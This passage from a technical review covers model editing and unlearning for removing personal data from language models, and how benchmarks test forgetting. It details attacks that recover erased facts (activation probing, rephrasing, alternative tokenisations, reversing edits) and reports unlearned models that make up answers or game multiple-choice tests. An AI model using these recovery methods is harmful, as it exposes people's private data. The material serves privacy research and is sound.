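- *Rephrasing* needs no access to the activations. Another model writes four paraphrases of the question, and the attacker samples five answers to each.

After deletion with the empty response, these attacks recovered 37%, 38% and 29% of the facts. Probability delta still recovered 18% with a single guess. The old answer often appeared among the most probable tokens in the middle layers and disappeared before the last layer. It appeared more than ten layers above the edited matrix, so other parts of the model were probably still supplying the fact.

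Some of the recoveries may be good guesses. One CounterFact prompt asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located, and a model that had never read about the university could easily put Spain among 20 candidates. Patil and colleagues had no retrained model to measure how often this happens. A telephone number is harder to guess, but it consists of several tokens, and these experiments did not test multi-token answers.

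They then designed three defences. The head projection defence pushes the old answer out of the top tokens at intermediate layers as well as at the end. The maximum-entropy defence makes the predictions at those layers as even as possible across the vocabulary. The rephrasing defence applies fact erasure to several paraphrases at once. The table gives the share of facts recovered with 20 guesses, and the change in the model's accuracy on similar facts:

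| Target of the edit | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing | Change on similar facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
| Fact erasure | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
| Error injection | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 |
| Head projection defence | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 |
| Maximum-entropy defence | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| Rephrasing defence | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 |

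The maximum-entropy defence nearly stopped both attacks on the activations but did nothing against rephrasing, which requires only ordinary access to the model. The rephrasing defence worked only when the attacker used exactly the paraphrases from the edit. More aggressive edits made rephrasing less successful but also caused a change of 27.8 points on similar facts. Error injection, which ROME was built for, left almost every true answer readable in the middle layers.

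The maximum-entropy defence also worked less well on other models. In Llama-2-7B it kept the success rate of attacks on the activations below 5%, but rephrasing recovered 53% of the facts. In GPT-2 XL the probability delta attack still recovered 41%.

### Whether the edit reaches the stored fact

ROME's design assumes that an editor should change a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. At layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at the usual layers also worked for the many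 facts that tracing located elsewhere.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to explain. This is also evidence that an edit can succeed at almost any layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues found similar results in Mamba, where edits worked across a wide range of early and middle layers and in any of three matrices.

Hase and colleagues expected tracing to be more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing one, so they tested fact erasure with ROME and three other editing methods. Across all task variants they tried, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

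Hase and colleagues defend tracing because it helped to reveal the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Tracing fails only as a guide to which layer to edit for a particular fact. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model gathers over five or ten others. This is enough to correct a fact, but it is a serious weakness if the aim is to delete it, because the other layers may still contain the fact. The traces that Patil and colleagues found also suggest this.

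*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that a single mask, which blocks selected parts of an edited model, reversed over 70% of edits that were not used to fit it. The mask mainly removed excess attention and preserved the MLP pathways that still encoded the original facts. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME, suppress the retrieval of a fact and do not modify the stored knowledge.

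### Paraphrases, other names and implied facts

A ROME edit covers one subject, one relation and one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. By the same logic, an edit that removes the number after "Ana Ruiz, telephone" may not affect the answer to "Whose number is 555 0142?"

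The key also depends on the name. ROME computes $k_*$ at the last token of "Ana Ruiz", but "the maintainer of the software project" ends in a different token with a different key. The edit affects prompts that use this description only as far as the two keys overlap. Deleting a fact can also leave other facts that imply it. If a developer deletes the name of Ruiz's employer, the model may still store her office address and which company has its office there.

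Changing how a prompt is split into tokens can recover an edited-out answer without any rewording. A tokeniser normally splits text in one standard way, but other divisions of the same characters are possible. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found that 38.6% of these alternatives bypassed edits and localised forms of unlearning and brought back the original answer. Across five models, their method included the original answer among its five best candidates in 74.5% of cases, using only the released model. Accounting for alternative tokenisations during editing reduced the leaks but changed more of the neighbouring knowledge.

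A developer could make more edits, one for each name, relation and direction. This requires an editing method that can handle many facts at once, and the developer must be able to list every way of asking for the information.

### MEMIT

Meng and colleagues' follow-up method, MEMIT, edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. Let the columns of $K_*$ be the keys to edit and the columns of $R$ the differences between the new and old values. The update at a layer is

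$$W' = W + R K_*^\top \left(C + K_* K_*^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

ROME forces the edited key to return exactly $v_*$. MEMIT instead seeks the best compromise between the new pairs and the existing ones. Applied to the worked example with $C = I$, this formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the key $(1, 0)$ returns $(1, 0.5)$, exactly halfway between the old value and the new one.

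Such a compromise may explain why more facts leaked after deletion with MEMIT than with ROME in Patil and colleagues' tests. With the empty response, head projection recovered 67% of the CounterFact facts after MEMIT and 37% after ROME. On zsRE, a set of short questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, it recovered 89%. MEMIT also did less damage to similar facts, and Patil and colleagues suggest that its edits may have been weaker.

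### Editors built for personal data

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, aim at particular strings such as email addresses. REVS treats each column of an MLP's second matrix as a neuron that makes certain tokens more likely, and it edits the neurons that promote the tokens of the unwanted string:

1. It selects the layers in which the unwanted token ranks high, and in each of them the neurons that are both strongly active on the prompt and closely associated with the token.
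2. It multiplies a neuron by the matrix that converts activations into token scores, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. It lowers the score of the unwanted token and converts the scores back into a neuron. The conversion is inexact, so it repeats this step until the token has dropped far enough, to a rank of about 105,000 out of 128,256 in Llama-3-8B.

REVS does this only for the two rarest tokens of each string, because an attacker needs all of them to reconstruct it.

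Ashuach and colleagues found 205 email addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised, and removed 50 at a time. The forgetting score below reaches 100 when, for every address, at least one of the two tokens is no longer among the model's top 100 predictions. The next column shows how many of the other memorised addresses the model could still reproduce. The last column combines the model's resistance to three extraction attacks that use its activations.

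| Method | Forgetting | Other addresses kept | Resistance to extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 59.7 | 65.7% | 72.0 |
| MEMIT, adapted for deletion | 63.6 | 24.8% | 70.6 |
| Maximum-entropy defence | 69.8 | 20.2% | 72.8 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 24.3 | 51.0% | 42.1 |
| RMU | 15.1 | 32.6% | 29.8 |

REVS was the most precise of these methods, but it still destroyed a third of the addresses it should have kept. The resistance scores also overstate the protection from editing, since the unedited model already scored 91 out of 100 against one of the three attacks. REVS did much better on invented social security numbers, which the researchers had trained the model to memorise. It scored 98.9 for forgetting and preserved 82% of the other numbers. As with TOFU, the model had learned this data in a short round of fine-tuning. Ashuach and colleagues list numeric data and larger numbers of removals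 among the problems that need more work.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, observe that models tend to memorise personal data as part of a passage and much less as a fact about a named person. If that is right, an edit tied to the person's name changes the wrong association. Their method, PME, instead takes the 200 tokens that preceded the email address or telephone number in the training data, and edits the model to follow them with a harmless substitute such as "mail@domain.com". PME uses the same update as MEMIT but applies it to every layer, in proportion to that layer's estimated contribution to the original output.

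They tested PME on addresses, telephone numbers and URLs that GPT-J had memorised from the Pile. Before the edit, attacks that supplied the original context succeeded 2,655 times according to the paper's total, but its separate counts add up to 2,179. Both figures can count the same item up to three times, because the attacks used three context lengths. Only 5 of these attacks succeeded after PME, and 20 succeeded after MEMIT. Attacks that supplied only the person's name succeeded 114 times before the edit, 0 times after PME and 3 times after MEMIT.

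PME also changed the model's other output less than MEMIT did. When the researchers edited only telephone numbers and had GPT-J continue Wikipedia passages, the overlap with the original model's continuations was 0.96 after PME and 0.87 after MEMIT, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the longest context, PME left 5 of 161 telephone numbers extractable, and MEMIT left only 1.

These are the best figures for removing real personal data with an editor, but the test was narrow. PME edits only what an extraction attack has already found, and the researchers then repeated the same kinds of attack. They did not look for traces in the activations, where Patil and colleagues recovered most of their facts. Like retraining, PME also needs the original training text.

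### What the edit itself reveals

Editing a model leaves traces that retraining would not. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of detecting edited facts, and *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a small classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits from a model's outputs and activations. Baser and colleagues detected modified facts with an F1 score of 84.2%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

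Someone who has the weights from before and after the edit can also find out whom it concerned. Subtracting the two matrices and multiplying by $C$ gives

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda\, k_*^\top,$$

in which every row is a multiple of the subject's key. In the worked example the rows are $(-2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, both multiples of $k_* = (1, 0)$. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, compare this key with the keys of candidate names. On Llama-3-8B they identified over 99% of the edited subjects. They then worked out the relation by checking which prompts about that subject the edited model had become much more certain of, and could ask the original model for the answer.

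An attacker with the original model already has the data in some form, but does not know where to look among billions of weights. The attacker can use the edit to identify the person whose data it targets, but only with a list of candidates that includes that person. Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that mixes decoy subjects into the update, and report that it misleads the attack without weakening the edit.

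An edit can be reversed without the original weights. The update does not change the matrix's output for any input at right angles to $C^{-1}k_*$, so it affects only one input direction out of thousands, and it often stands out in that direction. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size, and drop the largest few. This restored the original model's next token for up to 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. All of these edits replaced one object with another, so an edit towards an empty answer might be harder or easier to reverse.

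*Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of model editing, argues that detecting edits is of limited use because the classifiers need examples of edits to train on and a list of facts to check. This objection applies much less to someone who already suspects that a particular person's data was removed than to someone searching a model with no particular fact in mind. Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing edits needs neither examples nor a list.

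Detecting an edit can also help the person who asked for the deletion. Baser and colleagues mention a regulator checking whether a company complied with a request, and a detectable edit is at least evidence that the company did something. But if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can detect the edit. Someone who kept the previous version could learn that Ana Ruiz had asked for her number to be removed, and look it up in that version.

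## The standard tests of forgetting and what a pass shows

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, list TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the benchmarks in common use. These are their main tests:

| Test | What goes in | What the software computes | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality (TOFU) | questions about the forget set, with right and wrong answers | whether the model's preference for right answers differs detectably from the retrained model's | a p-value above 0.05 |
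| Verbatim memorisation (MUSE) | the opening of a forget-set passage | overlap between the model's continuation and the true one | a score near or below the retrained model's |
| Knowledge memorisation (MUSE) | questions about the forget set | overlap between the model's answers and the right ones | a score near or below the retrained model's |
| PrivLeak (MUSE) | forget-set passages and similar unseen ones | how easily an attacker can tell them apart, relative to the retrained model | between −5% and 5% |
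| Multiple-choice accuracy (WMDP) | questions with four options | the share of right letters | about 25% |

Every test except the last needs a retrained model, either to calculate the score or to show what score to expect. Researchers can train one with little compute for TOFU and MUSE, but nobody has a retrained version of a deployed chatbot.

### The truth ratio in TOFU

GA and NPO lower the probability of one recorded answer, so a test that used only that wording could miss a fact that the model still has. Maini and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of each right answer, and five wrong answers with the same structure. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase gives her "primary literary genre" as historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers puts romance in its place. Write $y_p$ for the paraphrase, $y_1, \ldots, y_5$ for the wrong answers and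 $|y|$ for an answer's length in tokens. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)^{1/|y_j|}}{\pi_\theta(y_p \mid x)^{1/|y_p|}}.$$

As in SimNPO, the exponents turn each answer's probability into a typical probability per token. If this is 0.5 for the right answer and averages 0.1 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.2, and the model clearly favours the right answer. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might give every genre 0.3, for a ratio of 1.

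A ratio below 1 does not prove that the model remembers anything, because it may have guessed well from a name or a birthplace. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's.

### Forget quality is a p-value

The software computes the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. It then compares the two lists with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value $r$, the test takes the share of each list that lies at or below $r$. The statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares over all values of $r$. With $n$ answers in each list, the test finds a difference at significance level $\alpha$ if

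$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}.$$

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the smallest $\alpha$ at which the test rejects the null hypothesis. Unless $D$ is very small, $p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$.

A very low p-value is strong evidence that the two models differ. When Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all the authors with one that had never seen the 10% forget set, it was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and the size of difference that can escape it depends on the number of answers:

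| Share to forget | Answers from each model | Largest gap $D$ that passes at the 5% level | p-value for a gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

An unlearned model can pass the smallest task while still clearly favouring the truth on 12 of the 40 questions, if it matches the retrained model on the other 28. The gap is then at most 12/40, or 0.30, and the p-value is about 0.055. On the largest task, a model could keep 38 of the 400 answers and still pass. Each author has 20 questions, so those 38 answers could include everything the model had learned about one person.

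Because the p-value depends so heavily on $n$, forget quality does not measure how similar two models are. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1.0. By the full Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula, a gap of 0.10 (4 answers out of 40) still gives that score. On the 10% task, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.04, which fails. A test of equivalence would instead assume that the models differ by more than a stated tolerance, and they would pass only if the data ruled that out. With 40 answers, they could pass only if the tolerance were large.

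The test also pools the ratios from all the questions, ignoring which question each came from. If an unlearned model retains information about one author but assigns unusually high probability to false answers about another, the two lists of ratios can still have similar distributions.

A more direct test would train and unlearn many copies of the model and compare their outputs on each example. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies, which is not feasible with large language models. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio over the probability of an answer because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities. They also checked that their test does not raise false alarms. When they compared models retrained without 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, using only authors that none of the models had seen,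 the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99.

They acknowledge that a model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble the retrained model's. They therefore read forget quality together with model utility, which such a model would fail. This works if the model breaks down on every subject. But model utility leaves out the forget set, so it cannot detect a model that breaks down only when asked about the forgotten authors, as NPO's did in experiments by Mekala and colleagues.

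### Verbatim and knowledge memorisation in MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented authors. The text comes from BBC news articles published after the base model's release, and from the Harry Potter books, which are used with a base model that had not trained on them. The news forget set has 0.8 million tokens, about five times as many as the whole of TOFU.

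The test of verbatim memorisation gives the model the first tokens of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the true one. The score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Jang and colleagues' extraction likelihood also compares continuations, but counts runs of consecutive tokens. The test of knowledge memorisation uses questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about excerpts from the text, and the score is the overlap between the model's answers and GPT-4's. Lee and colleagues also apply this measure to the retain set to test utility.

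These are some of the results for the news articles, with all scores out of 100 except PrivLeak:

| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | PrivLeak | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| GA with a retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| GA with a KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
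| NPO with a retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

The retrained model was not trained on the forget-set articles but still scores 20.8 and 33.1, because some phrases and answers are predictable. Anyone testing a real system would need baselines like these to interpret its results, since a score of 27 could mean that the model has memorized part of an article or that the article is easy to guess.

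GA passes both memorisation tests with a score of zero because the model no longer produces anything useful. Lee and colleagues guard against such misleading passes by testing six properties together: the two kinds of memorisation, privacy leakage, utility, and how well the method works with larger forget sets and with successive requests. They found that utility fell as the forget set grew and when they ran four removals in succession. A company that receives erasure requests every month would face both problems.

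Word overlap is also an imprecise measure of whether a model retains a fact. An answer can share most of its words with the correct one but contain the wrong telephone number, or give the right number in otherwise different words. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that MUSE does not check whether an attacker could extract the information from a model's activations.

### PrivLeak

PrivLeak tests whether anyone can tell that the forget set was in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record helped train a diagnostic model for a disease. Anyone who learned that the record was in the training data would also learn that the patient has the disease, even if the model never repeated a word of the record.

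A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. MUSE uses one called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable tokens in a passage. A passage from the training data usually contains fewer tokens that surprise the model. The software runs the attack on forget-set passages and on *hold-out* passages, which come from the same source but which the model never trained on. It then computes the AUC, here the probability that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random hold-out passage. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack cannot tell them apart. PrivLeak compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

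$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47 and the original model's was almost 0, which gives the original a PrivLeak of nearly −100%. NPO with a retain loss scored 105.8%, so its AUC was about 0.97. It had made the forgotten articles so much less probable than unseen ones that an attacker could identify them almost perfectly by picking the least probable passages. NPO with a KL penalty left the articles nearly as recognisable as before.

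PrivLeak is valuable because it penalises a method for forgetting too much as well as too little. But GA almost passed, at 5.2%, even though it had ruined the model, which gave all text equally low probability. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% Prob results can depend on which passages the researchers use and can vary widely between random samples. MUSE could split its news articles at random into forget, retain and hold-out sets, but someone removing the pages about Ana Ruiz would need to find comparable pages that the model was not trained on.

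### Why membership inference is a weak witness

If a membership attack finds no sign of the data after unlearning, the result means little unless the same attack worked before. Lee and colleagues' attack did, because fine-tuning had made the model very good at predicting the articles. In the main training run of a large model, most pages appear only once or a few times, and the model, like GPT-2, predicts them hardly better than unseen text. An attack that relies on this difference can do little better than guessing even before unlearning, and it will then do just as badly after an unlearning method that did nothing.

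An attack's average accuracy can hide serious exposure, even when the attack works. Suppose an attack is right 55% of the time on 200 forgotten examples, against 50% for guessing. It might be slightly better than guessing on all of them, or always right on 20 and no better than guessing on the rest. Both average 55%, but in the second case the people whose data are in those 20 examples have no protection.

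*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of attack. A *population attack* uses one rule for every example, such as a threshold on the loss. A *per-example attack* accounts for some examples being easier to predict than others. For each example, the attacker trains many models that learn and then unlearn it, and many that never see it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's scores on the example and checks which curve better fits the score from the model under attack.

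The first tests used small image classifiers, with 256 trained models and 10,240 unlearning runs. Before unlearning, the population attack and the per-example attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like success, but the per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. Some forgotten images became easier to identify than before unlearning. Images in the retain set were also exposed. After gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, the attack worked better than before on nearly 70% of them.

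For their language model experiments, they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 S on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own, which were random strings, invented private facts such as a named person's salary, and false statements. They then tried to unlearn one of these groups at a time, either with GA or by further training on the retain set. Neither method successfully unlearned any group, as measured by the per-example attack. In the tests with further training, the attack's accuracy never fell below 80% except on the random strings. Its accuracy on those was lowest after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass it was as high as it had been at the start.

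The per-example attack needs the training procedure, similar data and enough computing power to train many models, so few outsiders could carry it out. Hayes and colleagues agree that it may be unrealistic, but argue that privacy is about the worst case and that evaluations should use the strongest attack available. They also found that the unlearning methods ranked in much the same order under both attacks. The population attack, which needs less computing power, may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, though not for deciding whether any one person's data is safe.

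### Multiple-choice accuracy

On WMDP, a score near 25% counts as successful forgetting, but a model that always chose B would score about the same if the right answers were spread evenly over the letters. The score therefore does not distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one whose answers no longer depend on the options.

*Unlearners Can Lie* reports an experiment that separates the two. The researchers added a fifth option meaning "I don't know" and counted how often unlearned models chose it. Methods in the GA and NPO family chose it most often, which looks like honest ignorance. But these models kept choosing the option after the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, which a model choosing by meaning should have avoided. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the options, the rate fell towards chance, because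 the models had been choosing a position on the list.

### Prompts and filters that do as well as unlearning

A developer can pass a test that checks only a model's output by changing the output without changing the weights. Thaker and colleagues tried this on three benchmarks using *guardrails*, which are instructions added to the user's question and filters on the question or the answer.

The first benchmark has 300 questions about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 scores each answer for familiarity with the books. Telling Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never heard of the books halved its familiarity score, though 20 steps of an unlearning method based on fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same instruction, the larger Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 7B model did after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama-2 model, including the unlearned ones. These last two comparisons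 show that a prompt can easily satisfy the benchmark, but they are between different models, so they don't show that prompting beats unlearning on the same model. The instruction also reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 58% to 19%.

On TOFU, a similar instruction did not change the answers. The filter on authors' names worked, but it makes TOFU's truth ratio undefined. Most of the paraphrased correct answers contain the author's name, so the filter gives them a probability of zero and the formula divides by zero.

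On WMDP, the instruction was to answer incorrectly if the question could help someone create a weapon. The filter used Llama-2-7B to judge whether a question was suitable for a general college exam, and asked for a wrong answer if the question was not.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
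| Filter on the question | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |

RMU did much better than guardrails on biology and cybersecurity. It did not lower the chemistry score, but it had no forget set for chemistry. So guardrails matched or came close to unlearning on some of these tests and did clearly worse on others.

Thaker and colleagues say they are not dismissing the benchmarks, and their experiments assume a user who asks ordinary questions and does not try to bypass the guardrail. For such a user, hiding the information may be enough. They object that many papers justify changing the weights as the only true form of unlearning, then use tests that cannot detect whether the weights have changed. A regulator who saw only a good TOFU or WMDP score could not tell whether a company had removed Ana Ruiz's number or hidden it behind a filter.

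### Testing the tests

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) evaluated twelve measures of forgetting. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, in varied wording and formats, and 30 on similar text without those facts. They scored each measure's *faithfulness* by how well it separates the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

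They also checked whether a good score survives changes to the model, using about 400 unlearned models and discarding those that had lost too much utility or failed the measure in question. One change was storing the weights in 4 bits each, which saves memory and adds no information about the forget set. The other was relearning, in which both the unlearned and the retrained model train briefly on the forget set. A relearning value of 0.5 means that the unlearned model's score rises by twice as much as the retrained model's, which suggests that the measure had missed information still in the unlearned model.

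| Measure | Faithfulness | Stability under 4-bit storage | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, which ranked first, depends on how much of a text's opening the model needs before it can reproduce the rest. The truth ratio was the most faithful measure, but models that passed it relearned quickly. The four membership inference measures were also faithful but did poorly under both changes, and Dorna and colleagues advise against relying on them alone. They did not include forget quality among the twelve measures, so its p-value has not had the same scrutiny as the truth ratio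 from which it is calculated.

High faithfulness does not show that a measure works on unlearned models, because all 60 models in that part of the study were trained normally, without unlearning. A measure can be good at detecting a fact in an ordinary model and still miss it in one trained not to output it. The stability tests come closer to that case.

Dorna and colleagues then used the best measures to rank eight unlearning methods on TOFU. A higher forgetting score meant less remaining knowledge. GA with a retain loss had a forgetting score of 0.97, compared with only 0.31 for the retrained model, but its privacy score was 0.003 because it behaved so differently from the retrained model. SimNPO ranked first overall, with a forgetting score of 0.32. RMU was a close second, and NPO scored far lower. Combining the scores differently produced a very different order.

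The way developers choose settings also makes a pass weaker evidence of forgetting. Yang and colleagues found that the training loss moved steadily in one direction during unlearning, while the test scores first improved and then got worse. Developers therefore have to train several versions and keep the one that tests best. That version's score may be partly due to chance, so a fair test would use questions that weren't used to choose it.

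### TRIAGE: measuring the change in the weights

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure what an unlearning method did inside the model. They use three sets of text: the forget set, an *adjacent* set on the same subject that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. For each weight $\theta_i$ and each set $C$, they compute the average squared gradient of the loss,

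$$F_i(C; \theta) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x; \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

which is large if a small change to that weight would strongly affect the model's predictions for that text. They then measure how far the whole list of values has moved between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta') \rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta) \rVert}.$$

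An update counts as a *no-op* if every shift is below 1.5%. It is *globally destructive* if general text shifts by more than 1%, and by at least three quarters as much as the forget set or the adjacent set, whichever shifts more. Otherwise it is *partially localised* if the forget set shifts more than the adjacent set, and *collateral dominant* if it does not.

They applied this to twelve methods, four models and all three benchmarks, and found that methods with similar test scores could change a model in very different ways. With Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, RMU shifted the forget set by 7.05%, the adjacent set by 6.04% and general text by 0.24%, so it counts as partially localised. Adaptive RMU shifted them by 6.43%, 6.62% and 0.50%, so it counts as collateral dominant. The numbers don't support as sharp a contrast as these labels imply, because the adjacent-set figures have a margin of error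 above one percentage point. Both methods disturbed harmless neighbouring text about as much as the text they were meant to remove.

TRIAGE needs the weights of both models but no retrained model, which is an advantage for testing real systems. Ataee and Triantafillou state that a large shift is evidence that the model changed but does not prove that the knowledge is gone. A small shift is also ambiguous, because removing a few lightly learned examples may require little change. They place TOFU and MUSE's news articles closer to that case than WMDP, whose target is a whole area of knowledge. One person's telephone number is likely to be a similar case, so a no-op could mean that the method failed or that there was little to change.

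### Honesty about what the model no longer knows

*Unlearners Can Lie* proposes a different standard, under which a model asked about forgotten material should say that it does not know, and keep saying so when asked again. The paper counts a response as dishonest if the model states the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or refuses at first and then answers when the question is reworded or repeated.

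One test of forgetting measures the share of forget-set questions that a model refuses, then multiplies it by the proportion of refusals that hold after a follow-up question. If a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and then answers 30 of those 60 after a follow-up, its score falls from 60% to 30%. The evaluation also includes multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, because a model may refuse questions it could still answer. A method that trains models to say "I don't know" had a high refusal rate, but the models' multiple-choice accuracy showed that they retained much of the knowledge.

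None of the nine methods they tested met the whole standard. RMU did best overall, but when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the RMU model made up a description of the drug. The NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. Their own method, ReVa, further trains an RMU model so that its activations on forgotten questions resemble those that accompany a refusal. ReVa's refusal rate after two rounds was nearly twice that of the next best method.

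This standard can conflict with resemblance to a retrained model. Language models often invent details about people who don't appear in their training data, and a retrained model might do so for Ana Ruiz. An unlearned model that did the same could score well on forget quality but fail the honesty test. A model that refused questions about Ruiz but answered freely about other strangers would pass the honesty test but score poorly on forget quality, and its refusal would reveal that somebody had asked for her data to be removed. To meet both standards, a model would have to say that it has no information whenever it is asked about a private person it didn't learn about. Whether it does so depends on how the developer trained it, long before any erasure request arrived.

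## Getting removed information back

The standard tests consist mostly of ordinary questions. Someone who wants the removed information can also reword the questions, train the model further or compare it with an earlier version. How much they recover depends largely on their access to the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes attackers who can only question the model, those who also know something about it (such as its architecture, or that a developer applied unlearning), and those who have the weights. Most published evaluations assume the first kind, which understates the risk for any model that people can download.

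A recovery rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a model retrained without the removed data. If the same attack would get the same answers from that model, the attacker has guessed them or taught them to the model rather than recovering removed information.

### Reworded questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU and used four methods to make it forget two of the 200 authors. They then asked the 40 forget-set questions in eight kinds of wording, including role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical framing and multiple choice. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

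| Method | Forget quality | Success rate, average of eight wordings | Nearly plain question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

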